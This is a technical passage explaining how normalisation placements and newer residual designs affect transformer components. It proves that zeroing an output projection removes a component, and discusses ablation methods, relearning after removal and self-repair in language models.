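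Figliolia and Millidge, of the company Zyphra, control the relative size of each write directly. Their norm-agnostic network (NAG) stores the stream's direction $\bar{x}$, a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, separately from its length. It deletes the part of each layer's output that lies along the stream and gives the rest, $f^{\perp}$, a length of $\sqrt{d}$. The direction then changes to

$$\bar{x}' = \frac{\bar{x}+\alpha m f^{\perp}}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2m^2}}.$$

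Here $\alpha$ is a learned number for the layer, and $m$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. The network adds the logarithm of the denominator to a running record of the length. Initialising $\alpha$ at $1/\sqrt{l}$ reproduces the growth of independent writes, and training can then change $\alpha$. With $\alpha m = 1$, a write along $c$ contributes 0.707 to the reader $u$, whether $r$ is (2, 2, −2, −2) or ten times longer.

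NAG had a lower training loss than a pre-norm baseline at every depth tested, from 18 to 40 layers. Each model had 900 million parameters, used 150 million of them per token, and was trained on 50 billion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short texts, NAG's advantage grew from 0.9 percentage points at 18 layers to 1.9 at 40. The baseline's score hardly rose beyond 22 layers. Its residual stream vectors were up to 120 times as long as NAG's, and each additional layer added less to their total rotation. In NAG, the total rotation kept growing roughly in proportion to depth.

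This is better evidence that dilution does some harm, because the benefit increases with depth, as the theory predicts. But it doesn't isolate the cause, since NAG also adds gates and uses the recorded length to scale the final scores, which lets the stream's length directly control the model's confidence.

### Three placements of the normalisation

Let $F$ be an attention or MLP step, whose output is the sum of its components' writes, and let $N$ be the normalisation. The placement of $N$ determines how much of the model is affected when a component writes zero.

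| Placement | Stream after the step | If one component writes zero | If the whole step writes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x+F(N(x))$ | Other writes in the step stay the same | Stream stays the same |
| Post-norm | $N(x+F(x))$ | Divisor changes for the entire stream | $N$ still acts on the stream |
| Output norm | $x+N(F(x))$ | Divisor changes for the step's other writes | Stream stays the same if $N$ has no bias |

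OPEN-1B, the Llama models and Qwen 3 use pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer and BERT-Large used post-norm. Models with output norms usually also have a pre-norm, as Gemma 2 does. This arrangement is called sandwich norm or Peri-Norm.

#### Post-norm

A post-norm step normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the stream can't grow. The next step reads the result without normalising it again. Apart from the gains, each step multiplies everything already in the stream by the same factor, so earlier writes fade. If every write is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, each normalisation divides the older content by $\sqrt{2}$, and after ten more steps a write has about 3% of its original strength. Late writes therefore dominate the final stream, the reverse of the imbalance in pre-norm models.

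The experiments by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. Removing early layers from BERT-Large did little harm, while removing late ones greatly reduced its accuracy. They tested BERT-Large on a different task from the pre-norm models, so the better comparison is between two 130-million-parameter models they trained themselves, which differed only in where normalisation was placed. In the post-norm model, the late layers again mattered most.

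A post-norm step that writes nothing can still change the stream. For example, if one step's normalisation produces (1, 1, −1, −1) before its gains of (2, 1, 1, 2) are applied, the step outputs (2, 1, −1, −2). The next step writes zero but normalises again, dividing by 1.58. With gains of 1, the result is (1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26), so a later neuron with input weights (0, 1, −1, 0) receives 1.26 instead of 2. If the first step's gains had all been 1 and its biases 0, the second normalisation would have changed nothing except for the effect of epsilon.

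The problem arises when someone inserts a whole new step that writes zero. A single head or neuron that writes zero in an existing step has no effect, because it adds nothing to the sum inside the normalisation.

#### Output norm

An output norm divides the summed output of a layer's heads by a single scale before it is added to the residual stream. Suppose a layer has two heads, with outputs (2, 2, −2, −2) and (2, −2, 2, −2). Their sum is (4, 0, 0, −4), which has a scale of 2.83, so after division each head's contribution has entries of size 0.707. Ablating the second head by setting its output to zero changes the sum to (2, 2, −2, −2) and lowers the scale to 2. The entries of the first head's contribution then grow to 1, a 41% increase that occurs before any later layer responds.

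The divisor also makes the step's total write insensitive to the size of its components' outputs. If both heads' outputs shrink to a tenth, the layer writes the same vector as before. Even a layer with a very small output therefore writes a full-size vector, unless the output is so small that epsilon dominates the divisor. Reducing the write smoothly to zero requires reducing the output norm's gain, which affects every component in the step. NAG has the same property, with $\alpha$ in place of the gain.

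Although output norms prevented the most extreme activations in the 7-billion-parameter experiments, they don't prevent dilution. If every step adds a vector of the same length, the stream still grows as $\sqrt{L}$, and later writes become shorter relative to it unless the gains grow too.

Some designs combine an output norm with a different kind of addition. In nGPT, and in the cheaper variant that Franke and colleagues developed, anGPT, a step moves the stream part of the way towards its normalised output $f$:

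$$x' = N\big(x+\alpha\,(f-x)\big).$$

Expanding the bracket gives $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha f$, so older content shrinks at every step. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, a write that is ten steps old counts for 35% as much as a new one. The variant replaces the outer $N$ with a fixed factor. Franke and colleagues report that it reached the same loss as a pre-norm model with normalised queries and keys in up to 40% less training. Its residual stream is no longer a plain sum, however.

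#### Very deep models

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares normalisation placements in models of up to 512 layers. Post-norm training diverged at 192 layers and above. Peri-Norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm improved up to 256 layers and was worse at 512. DeepNet, a post-norm design that enlarges the stream before each addition, improved with each increase in depth. LayerRoPE's own method, which widens the stream, had the lowest loss at every depth.

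The learning rate matters in such comparisons. Sun and colleagues used the same rate for every placement, and their post-norm models with 250 million parameters or more failed to train, with perplexities above 1,300. *LayerRoPE* reports searching for the best rate for each method at each depth, and the same methods still failed at great depth, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain those failures. This result also counts against LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy for very deep models, whatever its benefits at ordinary depths.

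### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with $n$ parallel ones, typically four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the company DeepSeek, write one step as

$$X' = H_{\text{res}}\,X + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F(H_{\text{pre}}\,X),$$

where each row of $X$ is one stream. $H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the attention or MLP step, and $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the output over the streams. $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the existing streams with one another. Most of the benefit comes from this mixing, which accounted for 0.022 of a total improvement in loss of 0.027 in their preliminary test.

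Each stream is still a sum of earlier writes, but the coefficients are no longer one. A write reaches a later layer multiplied by the $H_{\text{res}}$ of every step in between. The original design did not limit this product. Xie and colleagues found that it could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

DeepSeek-V4 uses their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). Because the columns of $H_{\text{res}}$ sum to one, mixing moves content between the streams without changing their total. The total is therefore still a plain sum, in which $H_{\text{post}}$ fixes each write's coefficient at the moment of writing.

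Suppose there are two streams, the neuron writes $c$ to the first, and each later step keeps 75% of each stream and exchanges 25% with the other. After one step, the streams contain 0.75$c$ and 0.25$c$. After many steps, each contains about 0.5$c$. The total is always $c$, but a layer's input depends on how its $H_{\text{pre}}$ weights the two streams.

The row and column sums are only approximately one, because the model computes each matrix by repeatedly rescaling its rows and columns (the Sinkhorn–Knopp method) and stops after 20 rounds. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) replaces this approximation with a more exact one. In small image classifiers, its version did better than mHC even when mHC used 30 rounds.

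As in an ordinary model, a component that writes zero adds nothing to any stream. But the streams still mix, so the whole step is the identity only if $H_{\text{res}}$ is. Unlike in an ordinary model, removing an active component can also change how later steps combine everything else, because the mixing matrices depend partly on the normalised streams.

### Attention residuals

With attention residuals, each layer chooses its own weighting of the earlier outputs. The embedding is $v_0$, the output of step $i$ is $v_i$, and the input to step $l$ is

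$$h_l = \sum_{i<l}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l\cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<l}\exp\big(q_l\cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)},$$

where $q_l$ is a learned vector. The weights add up to one and differ from token to token. A pre-norm then normalises $h_l$ as usual.

Each layer now reads its own weighted sum of earlier outputs instead of a shared one, so a virtual weight between two neurons has to include the reader's $\alpha$ for the writer. As Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals*, the vectors $q_l$ start at zero, so all outputs initially get the same weight. Each layer's input is then the plain sum divided by the number of terms. The pre-norm removes that division, so at the start of training each layer reads what it would with ordinary residual connections.

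A layer can later learn to counteract dilution. In the example with $r$ ten times longer, suppose the reader $u$ weights the added neuron's output by 0.8, and the embedding and the head's output by 0.1 each. Then $c$ contributes 0.62 to the reader, compared with 0.0995 in a plain sum.

Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so Kimi K3 and other large models use the block version, which keeps plain sums inside each block. *Attention Residuals* reports that about eight blocks recover most of the benefit. In tests across model sizes, the block version matched the loss of ordinary models trained with 1.25 times as much compute. When the Kimi Team trained a model with 48 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, the length of the layers' outputs stayed bounded and all the benchmark scores improved.

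The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also uses the block version. Each block contains eight attention or expert-MLP steps, equivalent to four ordinary layers. The model keeps a learned gain in the RMSNorm used to compare the outputs because this improved performance. However, the gain can let the outputs' lengths influence the weights again.

When a whole step writes zero in the full version, its score becomes $q_l\cdot 0 = 0$, but the softmax still assigns it some weight. This shrinks the weights of all other outputs by the same factor, which the pre-norm then removes. Later layers therefore read what they would read if the step didn't exist, apart from the effect of epsilon. In the block version, removing an active head changes the direction of its block's total. That can change how much weight later layers give to the entire block, including the writes of unrelated components.

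Because the weights must add up to one, a layer cannot take little from every source. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, argue that this encourages extreme values. They converted Llama-3.2-1B to attention residuals and continued its training. The largest activation rose from below 5 to as much as 28, and attention sinks became stronger. They reduced the problem by giving both softmaxes an empty option that can absorb some of the weight. These models switched to attention residuals only after learning their parameters with a plain sum, so the result may not apply to models that use attention residuals from the start. The bounded outputs in the 48-billion-parameter model suggest that it might not.

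### DynamicTanh

DynamicTanh leaves the addition alone and replaces the normalisation. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $a$, applies the S-shaped function tanh, and then applies a gain and bias:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh(a\,x)+\beta.$$

When tanh replaces LayerNorm, the residual stream is still a sum, and a component or step that writes zero leaves it unchanged. Reading the stream remains nonlinear. With LayerNorm, a reading splits into one term per write once the scale is known. The tanh of a sum doesn't split this way, so direct logit attribution has no equally simple counterpart.

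With $a$ = 0.5, gains of 1 and no biases, $r$ = (2, 2, −2, −2) becomes (0.76, 0.76, −0.76, −0.76), and $r+c$ = (4, 0, 0, −4) becomes (0.96, 0, 0, −0.96). The reading of $w$ drops from 0.76 to 0.48, although $w$ is at right angles to $c$. This 37% loss is larger than the 29% under LayerNorm. Because tanh flattens at large inputs, doubling the outer coordinates raises their tanh by only about a quarter, which doesn't make up for the inner coordinates falling to zero.

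If $a$ stays the same, growth of the stream reduces the reading of $u$ more than it does under LayerNorm. With $r$ ten times longer, every coordinate lies on the flat part of the curve, with or without $c$, so the reading is practically zero, compared with 0.0995 under LayerNorm. The write is detectable in a later layer only if $a$ is smaller; with $a = 0.05$, for example, the reading is 0.042.

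## Why does zeroing an output projection remove a component from later layers?

A component affects later layers only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. If we set the component's rows in the output projection to zero, that vector is zero at every token, whatever the component computes internally. The rest of the model then runs exactly as it would if the component did not exist. The component also stops affecting the scale used in later normalisations, because each normalisation computes its scale from the stream it receives.

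In the four-number example, suppose we replace the added neuron's output row, (1, −1, 1, −1), with (0, 0, 0, 0). The neuron's activation is still 2, but it now adds nothing to the stream. The stream returns from (4, 0, 0, −4) to (2, 2, −2, −2), the scale from 2.83 to 2, and the normalised copy to (1, 1, −1, −1). The reading of $w$ rises from 0.707 back to 1, although the neuron never wrote anything along $w$. This switches the later neuron with input weights $w$ and a bias of −0.8 back on.

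### The proof

Network A is the trained model with the component's output rows set to zero. Network B has the same weights but lacks the component, including its input weights. We can prove by induction that, given the same text, the two networks have the same residual stream at every token after every attention or MLP step.

1. Both networks start from the same embeddings, so their streams match before the first step.
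2. Suppose the streams match at every token before some step. The normalisation then produces the same scale and the same normalised copy in both networks. Every head that both networks contain computes the same queries, keys and values, so it has the same attention weights and the same write. Every neuron that both contain has the same activation and the same write. If the component belongs to this step, network A adds one extra term, which is $z^c W_O^c = z^c\,0 = 0$ for a head and $a_c w_c = a_c\,0 = 0$ for a neuron. The streams therefore also match after the step.
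3. Repeating this argument for each step in turn takes us to the last layer. The final normalisation and the unembedding receive the same stream in both networks, so they produce the same scores.

The residual streams must match at every token, not just the one whose scores we are examining, because an attention head also uses keys and values from earlier tokens.

Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, prove the central equalities for the opposite operation, enlarging a transformer without changing its output. They write the enlarged output projection as the old rows with zero rows underneath. Multiplying the longer list of activations by this matrix gives the old output plus zero, so the new neurons' input weights and biases can have any values, as can a new head's query, key and value weights. The same equation shows that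 zeroing a component's rows in the output projection is equivalent to removing the component. They also prove a version for part of a head, in which only some of the head's rows in $W_O$ are zero.

Zeroing the output projection removes the component only if the activation it multiplies is finite, because zero times infinity is undefined in computer arithmetic. Deleting the component instead can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, so the outputs of A and B may differ by rounding errors.

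The induction requires only that each step computes its result from quantities that already match, whatever the normalisation formula. It therefore also covers a single head or neuron in models with post-norm, output norms, DynamicTanh, hyper-connections or attention residuals.

However, zeroing the projection undoes the rescaling only if the model recomputes the scale. The stored statistics of batch normalisation, or the constant divisors in the altered GPT-2 models, would still reflect what the component used to write. Networks A and B would still match, because both would use the same stored numbers.

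### Which weights to set to zero

The rows to zero depend on the size of the component. The last column gives the number of weights to zero in OPEN-1B, which has no output biases.

| Component to remove | Set to zero | Weights in OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP neuron | Its row of $W_2$ (or $W_{\text{down}}$) | 2,048 |
| One attention head | Its block of rows in $W_O$ | 262,144 |
| A whole attention step | All of $W_O$ and the output bias $b_O$ | 4,194,304 |
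| A whole MLP | All of $W_2$ and the output bias $b_2$ | 11,534,336 |
| A whole layer | Everything in the two rows above | 15,728,640 |

Many programs store these matrices transposed, so a neuron's row may be a column in the file. Zeroing the wrong one would stop every neuron in the MLP from writing to one coordinate of the stream and leave the intended neuron almost intact.

The model adds an output bias once per step, however many heads or neurons the step contains, so a network without any one of those heads or neurons would still have the bias. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025), which trains models with removable heads and neurons, therefore keeps $b_O$ and $b_2$ when removing them.

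Zeroing a step's output weights doesn't fully remove the step if it has a nonzero output bias, because the bias still adds the same vector at every token. Suppose the bias is (0, 1, −1, 0) and the stream before the step is (2, 2, −2, −2). The stream becomes (2, 3, −3, −2), with a scale of 2.55, and a later neuron with input weights (0, 1, −1, 0) receives 2.35 instead of 2. Gesmundo and Maile's layer-addition theorem therefore requires the MLP's output weights and output bias to both be zero. Their attention step has no output bias.

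They add that the theorem also holds for output norms, because normalising a zero vector gives zero. This requires a small constant, epsilon, in the norm's denominator. Their formula omits it, which makes the result zero divided by zero.

Setting a head's internal result $z$ to zero during a run has the same effect as setting its block of $W_O$ to zero. Researchers disagree about whether "the output of a head" means $z$ or the projected vector $zW_O$. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that this doesn't matter when removing a head, because $zW_O$ is zero whenever $z$ is.

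Zeroing weights does not by itself make a model smaller or faster. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) calls the method functional zeroing and reports its savings as estimates, because the stored file still contains every weight. A developer can save memory by deleting the zeroed component, which the proof shows will not change the model's outputs, apart from rounding.

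### Why not zero other weights?

#### A neuron's input weights

If a neuron's input weights are zero, its activation no longer depends on the text, but its activation function still receives the input bias. In the example, an added ReLU neuron with a bias of 0.5 would have an activation of 0.5 and write (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) at every token. The stream would be (2.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2.5) and the scale 2.06, so $w$ would read 0.970 and $u$ 0.243, instead of 1 and 0. A negative bias would make a ReLU neuron output zero, but not a neuron whose activation function gives small negative outputs for negative inputs.

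In a SwiGLU neuron without biases, setting either set of input weights to zero makes the activation zero, which works just as well as zeroing the output row. Zeroing the output row is safer in general because the result doesn't depend on the activation function or on the biases inside the neuron.

#### Queries and keys

Zeroing a head's query weights doesn't silence it. If there is no query bias, every attention score becomes zero. The softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so the head writes the average of what it could have copied:

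$$\text{write at token } i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j\,W_O,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and the model reads from left to right. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *GatePrune*, note that this average can be large.

If we zero the queries in the earlier example, where a head gave 73% of its attention to one token and 27% to another, each token receives 50%. This changes what the head writes to the residual stream but doesn't remove it. Zeroing the queries can even increase the output of a head that normally writes almost nothing. For example, a head may give almost all its attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. With equal attention weights, the head also copies from all the other tokens.

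Saikumar and Varghese use query and key weights to choose which attention steps to remove. They multiply the two matrices and measure the size of the product, which limits how selectively the step can attend. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with 40 attention steps, this ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the increase in perplexity from removing each step on its own. But once they choose a step, they set its entire output to zero rather than its queries or keys. A low score is a useful sign that a step may be unimportant, but it doesn't imply that the step writes little to the residual stream.

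#### Values

Zeroing a head's value weights removes its output if the values have no bias. If they have a bias $b_V$, every value vector becomes $b_V$. Attention weights add up to one, so the weighted average is also $b_V$, and the head writes $b_V W_O$ at every token. GPT-2 has such biases, but according to *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32d* (2026), a blog post on training a similar model, they have since gone out of use because they don't improve performance.

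Zeroing a head's output rows may not fully remove the head if its value bias has been folded into the layer's shared output bias. The `weight_processing` module of TransformerLens, an interpretability library, describes a folding step that adds each head's $b_V W_O$ to the shared bias and sets $b_V$ to zero. This leaves the model's output unchanged. But if we then zero one head's block of $W_O$, the head's constant contribution stays in the shared bias. To remove the head completely, we must either zero its output rows before folding or also subtract its original $b_V W_O$ from the shared bias afterwards.

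Folding a LayerNorm bias causes a similar problem when input weights are zeroed. Folding moves the bias into the neuron's input bias or the head's value bias. If the neuron's input weights or the head's value weights are zeroed afterwards, the component still adds a constant vector to the residual stream, even if it originally had no bias.

#### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. *QK-Wanda* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 8B as having 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Zeroing one head's block of $W_O$ removes only that head's output, whereas zeroing a set of value weights removes the output of all four heads that share it.

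Methods for shrinking models handle this in different ways. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes each shared set together with all the query heads that use it, so in Llama 3.1 8B it must remove at least four query heads at a time. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) can remove query heads one at a time, and zeroes the shared weights only when no head in the group still uses them.

Sharing keys and values also halves the number of weights that belong to one head. With a stream of 4,096 numbers and heads of size 128, a head with its own keys and values has about 2.1 million weights. A query head in Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.05 million, half in its queries and half in its output rows. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning* warns against counting the shared weights as removed when only one query head is removed.

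### Removing the write at the source or at the end

Zeroing a component's rows in the output projection changes the input of every later layer. Subtracting the component's output from the final residual stream removes only its direct effect, because the changes it caused in later layers' outputs are still in the stream.

To see the difference, suppose the later neuron with input weights $w$ and a bias of −0.8 has the output row (10, 0, 0, −10). It is off while the added neuron is active. Without the added neuron, its activation is 0.2, so it writes (2, 0, 0, −2). If nothing else follows, the results are:

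| | Final stream | Reading of $w$ | Reading of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added neuron active | (4, 0, 0, −4) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Write subtracted at the end | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 1 | 0 |
| Output row set to zero | (4, 2, −2, −4) | 0.949 | 0.316 |

The subtraction restores the stream as it was just before the later neuron, but it doesn't restore what that neuron would have written. The two methods always give the same result for neurons in the last MLP, because no head or MLP follows them. They can give different results for heads in the last layer, because that layer's MLP reads what the heads write.

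Elhage and colleagues measure effects between these two extremes in attention-only models by running the model several times with the attention weights fixed at recorded values. In the first of these runs, they save each head's output but add zero to the stream in its place, so the loss reflects only the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding. In the next run, each head adds its saved output. The heads computed those outputs from the embedding alone, so this run includes paths through one head but not through two. Further runs include longer paths.

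In a two-layer model, paths on which one head copied what another had written contributed little to the reduction in loss. The attention weights were held fixed, so this measurement excluded any effects on them. The result also doesn't carry over to larger models, where most of a component's influence may pass through later layers, as it did for the first MLP of GPT-2 small.

#### Every token, including cached ones

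A temporary removal must also cover every token. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. To remove a head, they set its internal result to zero at every token in the prompt. If they had zeroed it only at the last token, where the answer appears, the head could still have written to earlier tokens, and heads in later layers could have carried that information to the last token.

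The same problem arises if someone zeroes the output rows while a model is generating text. Models cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time. If the component is in layer 10 of 24, the cached keys and values in layers 11 to 24 come from streams that contained its write. The streams of the two networks no longer match at every token, so the proof doesn't apply. The model must recompute those keys and values, usually by processing the whole text again. The cache for layers 1 to 10 remains valid because the model computes each layer's keys and values before that layer writes to the stream.

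Recomputing the cache doesn't change the words the model has already generated. The component may have influenced those words, and they remain in the model's input. The proof doesn't cover this influence because it compares two networks on the same text. A comparison free of this influence has to start again from the original prompt.

### What the proof leaves open

#### A different training history

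Network B's weights come from training with the component, so they would differ almost everywhere from those of a model trained without it from the start. In ordinary training, each text can change all the weights, so a text that changed the component also affected the rest of the model. The proof guarantees that the component's write is gone, but the model may retain some of what it learned along with the component. For comparison with a model that never learned the unwanted topic, Shilov and colleagues train separate models on data with that topic filtered out.

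The proof also doesn't guarantee that network B works well. Saikumar and Varghese removed ten attention steps from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.0 when they removed the steps with the weakest query and key weights, and 356 when they chose the steps at random. Both removals were exact in the sense of the proof, but the remaining layers had learned to rely on some of the missing steps much more than on others.

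#### The same information elsewhere

Suppose two neurons together write what the added neuron wrote, each with the output row (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and an activation of 2. Zeroing one output row removes that neuron's write completely, but the other neuron's write, (1, −1, 1, −1), remains in the stream. Kadir and colleagues describe earlier work on "degenerate" neurons, in which several neurons carry the same fact and disabling any one doesn't remove it. Testing components one at a time can therefore underestimate their importance. As a check, Kadir and colleagues also remove heads cumulatively, at each stage choosing the head whose loss does the most further damage. Other components can also change what they write in response to a removal, which adds to this overlap.

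*Exceeding Structural Pruning for Diffusion Transformers without Training* (2026) uses such overlap to compress image and video generators. After deleting whole heads, the method refits the remaining rows of $W_O$ so that the surviving heads reproduce the attention step's original output as closely as possible. The surviving heads then write part of what the deleted heads wrote, so the result differs from the original network without those heads. This is useful for compression but would defeat the purpose of removing an unwanted capability.

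#### Surviving inner weights

Zeroing a neuron's output row leaves its input weights intact, so the neuron still activates on the same inputs. Someone with access to the original streams could recover the row from one token by dividing the difference between the streams with and without the neuron by the neuron's activation. In the example, the difference is (2, −2, 2, −2) and the activation is 2, so the deleted row is (1, −1, 1, −1). Recovering the output projection of a head of size 128 takes 128 tokens whose vectors before the projection are linearly independent.

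Without the original residual streams, the output rows would have to be learned through further training on text. The activations would help, because the gradient for an output row is the neuron's activation times the gradient at the residual stream. A neuron that still activates on the right tokens therefore gets a training signal on exactly those tokens.

Setting the input weights and input bias to zero as well keeps further training from restoring the neuron. With the usual activation functions, the activation is then zero, so the output row gets no gradient. The input weights and bias get none either, because their gradient passes through the output row. Gradient descent therefore leaves the neuron at zero. The same holds for an attention head whose value weights, value bias and output rows are all zero. In grouped-query attention, other heads may still use the same values, so further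 training can make a removed head contribute again even if its queries are zero. Deleting the head from the architecture prevents this.

Shilov and colleagues set both the output rows and the inner weights of their removable heads and neurons to zero. Zeroing the inner weights prevents anyone from reusing them, but other parts of the model can still learn the same function.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested relearning in small models they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it rose to 0.915.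 Part of the removed concept had moved to neurons in earlier layers, often ones that had responded to similar words before the removal.

This fast recovery is weak evidence that knowledge survived the removal, since the original training on this task took only three passes. The model may have learned the task again from the same data. A comparison with random pruning in DistilGPT2 is also inconclusive, because the randomly pruned model had more performance to recover. Removing random neurons reduced the F1 score to 0.219, while removing the place-name neurons reduced it only to 0.385. To separate surviving knowledge from new learning, one would have to compare the pruned model's recovery with the training of a model that had never learned the task.

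## What do the remaining parts do when a component is removed?

Removing a component deletes exactly what it wrote to the residual stream, but the model's output can change by much less or much more than the component's direct effect. This happens because later components write something different and the final normalisation rescales what remains. Researchers call it self-repair when these changes make up for part of the loss. The damage exceeds the direct effect when later components depended on what the removed component wrote.

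### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its write with something else while the model runs. Zero ablation inserts zeros, which is the exact removal described in the previous section, and measures how the network performs without the component. Mean ablation inserts the component's average write over many texts. This keeps whatever the component writes regardless of the input, so it measures how much the output depends on the component's response to this particular text. Resample ablation inserts the component's write from another text, and researchers usually average the results over several such texts. It measures how much the output depends on the write coming from this text rather than another.

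Suppose the added neuron in the four-number example is a gated neuron with an activation of 2 on the current text, 1.5 on average, and −1 on another text.

| Ablation | Activation | Scale | Reading of $w$ | Reading of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.83 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Resample | −1 | 2.24 | 0.894 | −0.447 |

Mean ablation has little effect here because the neuron's activation is close to its average. The neuron is still needed, since zero ablation removes the whole reading of $u$.

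Zero, mean and resample ablation can all give later layers a residual stream unlike any they received in training. Zero ablation also deletes the constant part of a component's output, which later weights may rely on. Mean ablation can insert a vector that the component never writes, for example when a neuron's activation is either 0 or 3 and the mean is 1.5. Resample ablation inserts an output that the component produces on another input, but that output may be inconsistent with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that models never learned to respond sensibly to such states. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's norm most, or holding the normalisation scales fixed.

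Setting a neuron's activation to zero can also push later layers toward a particular answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on a false version of it, and later layers use the difference to classify the statement. Setting the activation to 0 on the true statement moves it far past 3, the value for "false". On the false statement, the same ablation strengthens the existing signal for "false". The neutral value in this example is 4, halfway between the two.

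Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turn this into a scale of doses. If $m$ is the midpoint, $v$ the inserted value and $\Delta$ the other version's activation minus this one's, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the run unchanged, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one. In mean ablation, the doses average near 0 if the mean covers equal numbers of true and false statements, although a pair with a small difference can still get a large dose. In resample ablation, the dose depends on which text the researcher draws.

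### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single attention heads. In Pythia-1B, they resample-ablated each head over a million tokens of the Pile, the text that the model was trained on. They also tested smaller Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For each token they recorded the logit of the correct next token, after subtracting the average logit of the vocabulary, and defined

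$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

$\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct logit attribution, which the paper calls its direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a head with a positive contribution means later components did worse without it. The paper calls this downstream breakage and does not study it further.

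Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. In every model family they tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it usually left a small loss.

Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. Two heads in Pythia-410M showed clear self-repair on average, but on single tokens the compensation ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Another head in the same model often had a large direct effect, but this effect was not clearly related to how much the logit changed when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

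### The part due to the final normalisation

In the Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel, so no component reads what the last layer's heads write. Ablating these heads still produced self-repair, and only the final normalisation can be responsible. With $S$ for the scale before the ablation and $S'$ for the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

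Suppose a token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The smaller divisor raises the existing logit by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% scale change offsets 38% of the loss because it multiplies the whole logit.

If the scale fell by 5%, the logit would be 9.5/0.95 = 10, and the removal would have no effect on it. A 5% drop is realistic, since Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M could shorten the stream by around that much. On some tokens, zero ablation raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

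Removing a head tends to lower the LayerNorm scale because heads often write partly in the direction of the residual stream, particularly when several components favour the same next token. Rushing and Nanda picked one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M as a clear case. Removing it lowered the scale on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

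Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of self-repair comes from the final scale. To get this figure, they divided the repair due to the scale by the head's direct effect on each token, capped the result between 0 and 100%, and averaged. This gives a share of the direct effect, not of the self-repair, although the paper describes it both ways. The caps were needed because tokens with tiny direct effects otherwise produced absurd averages, but they also make the figure ambiguous. It could mean that the rescaling outweighs the direct effect on 30% of tokens and repairs nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

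Whether the final rescaling counts as repair depends on the definition. Baroni and colleagues include it in the direct effect, and by their definition a last-layer head in Pythia has no self-repair because no later component responds to its removal.

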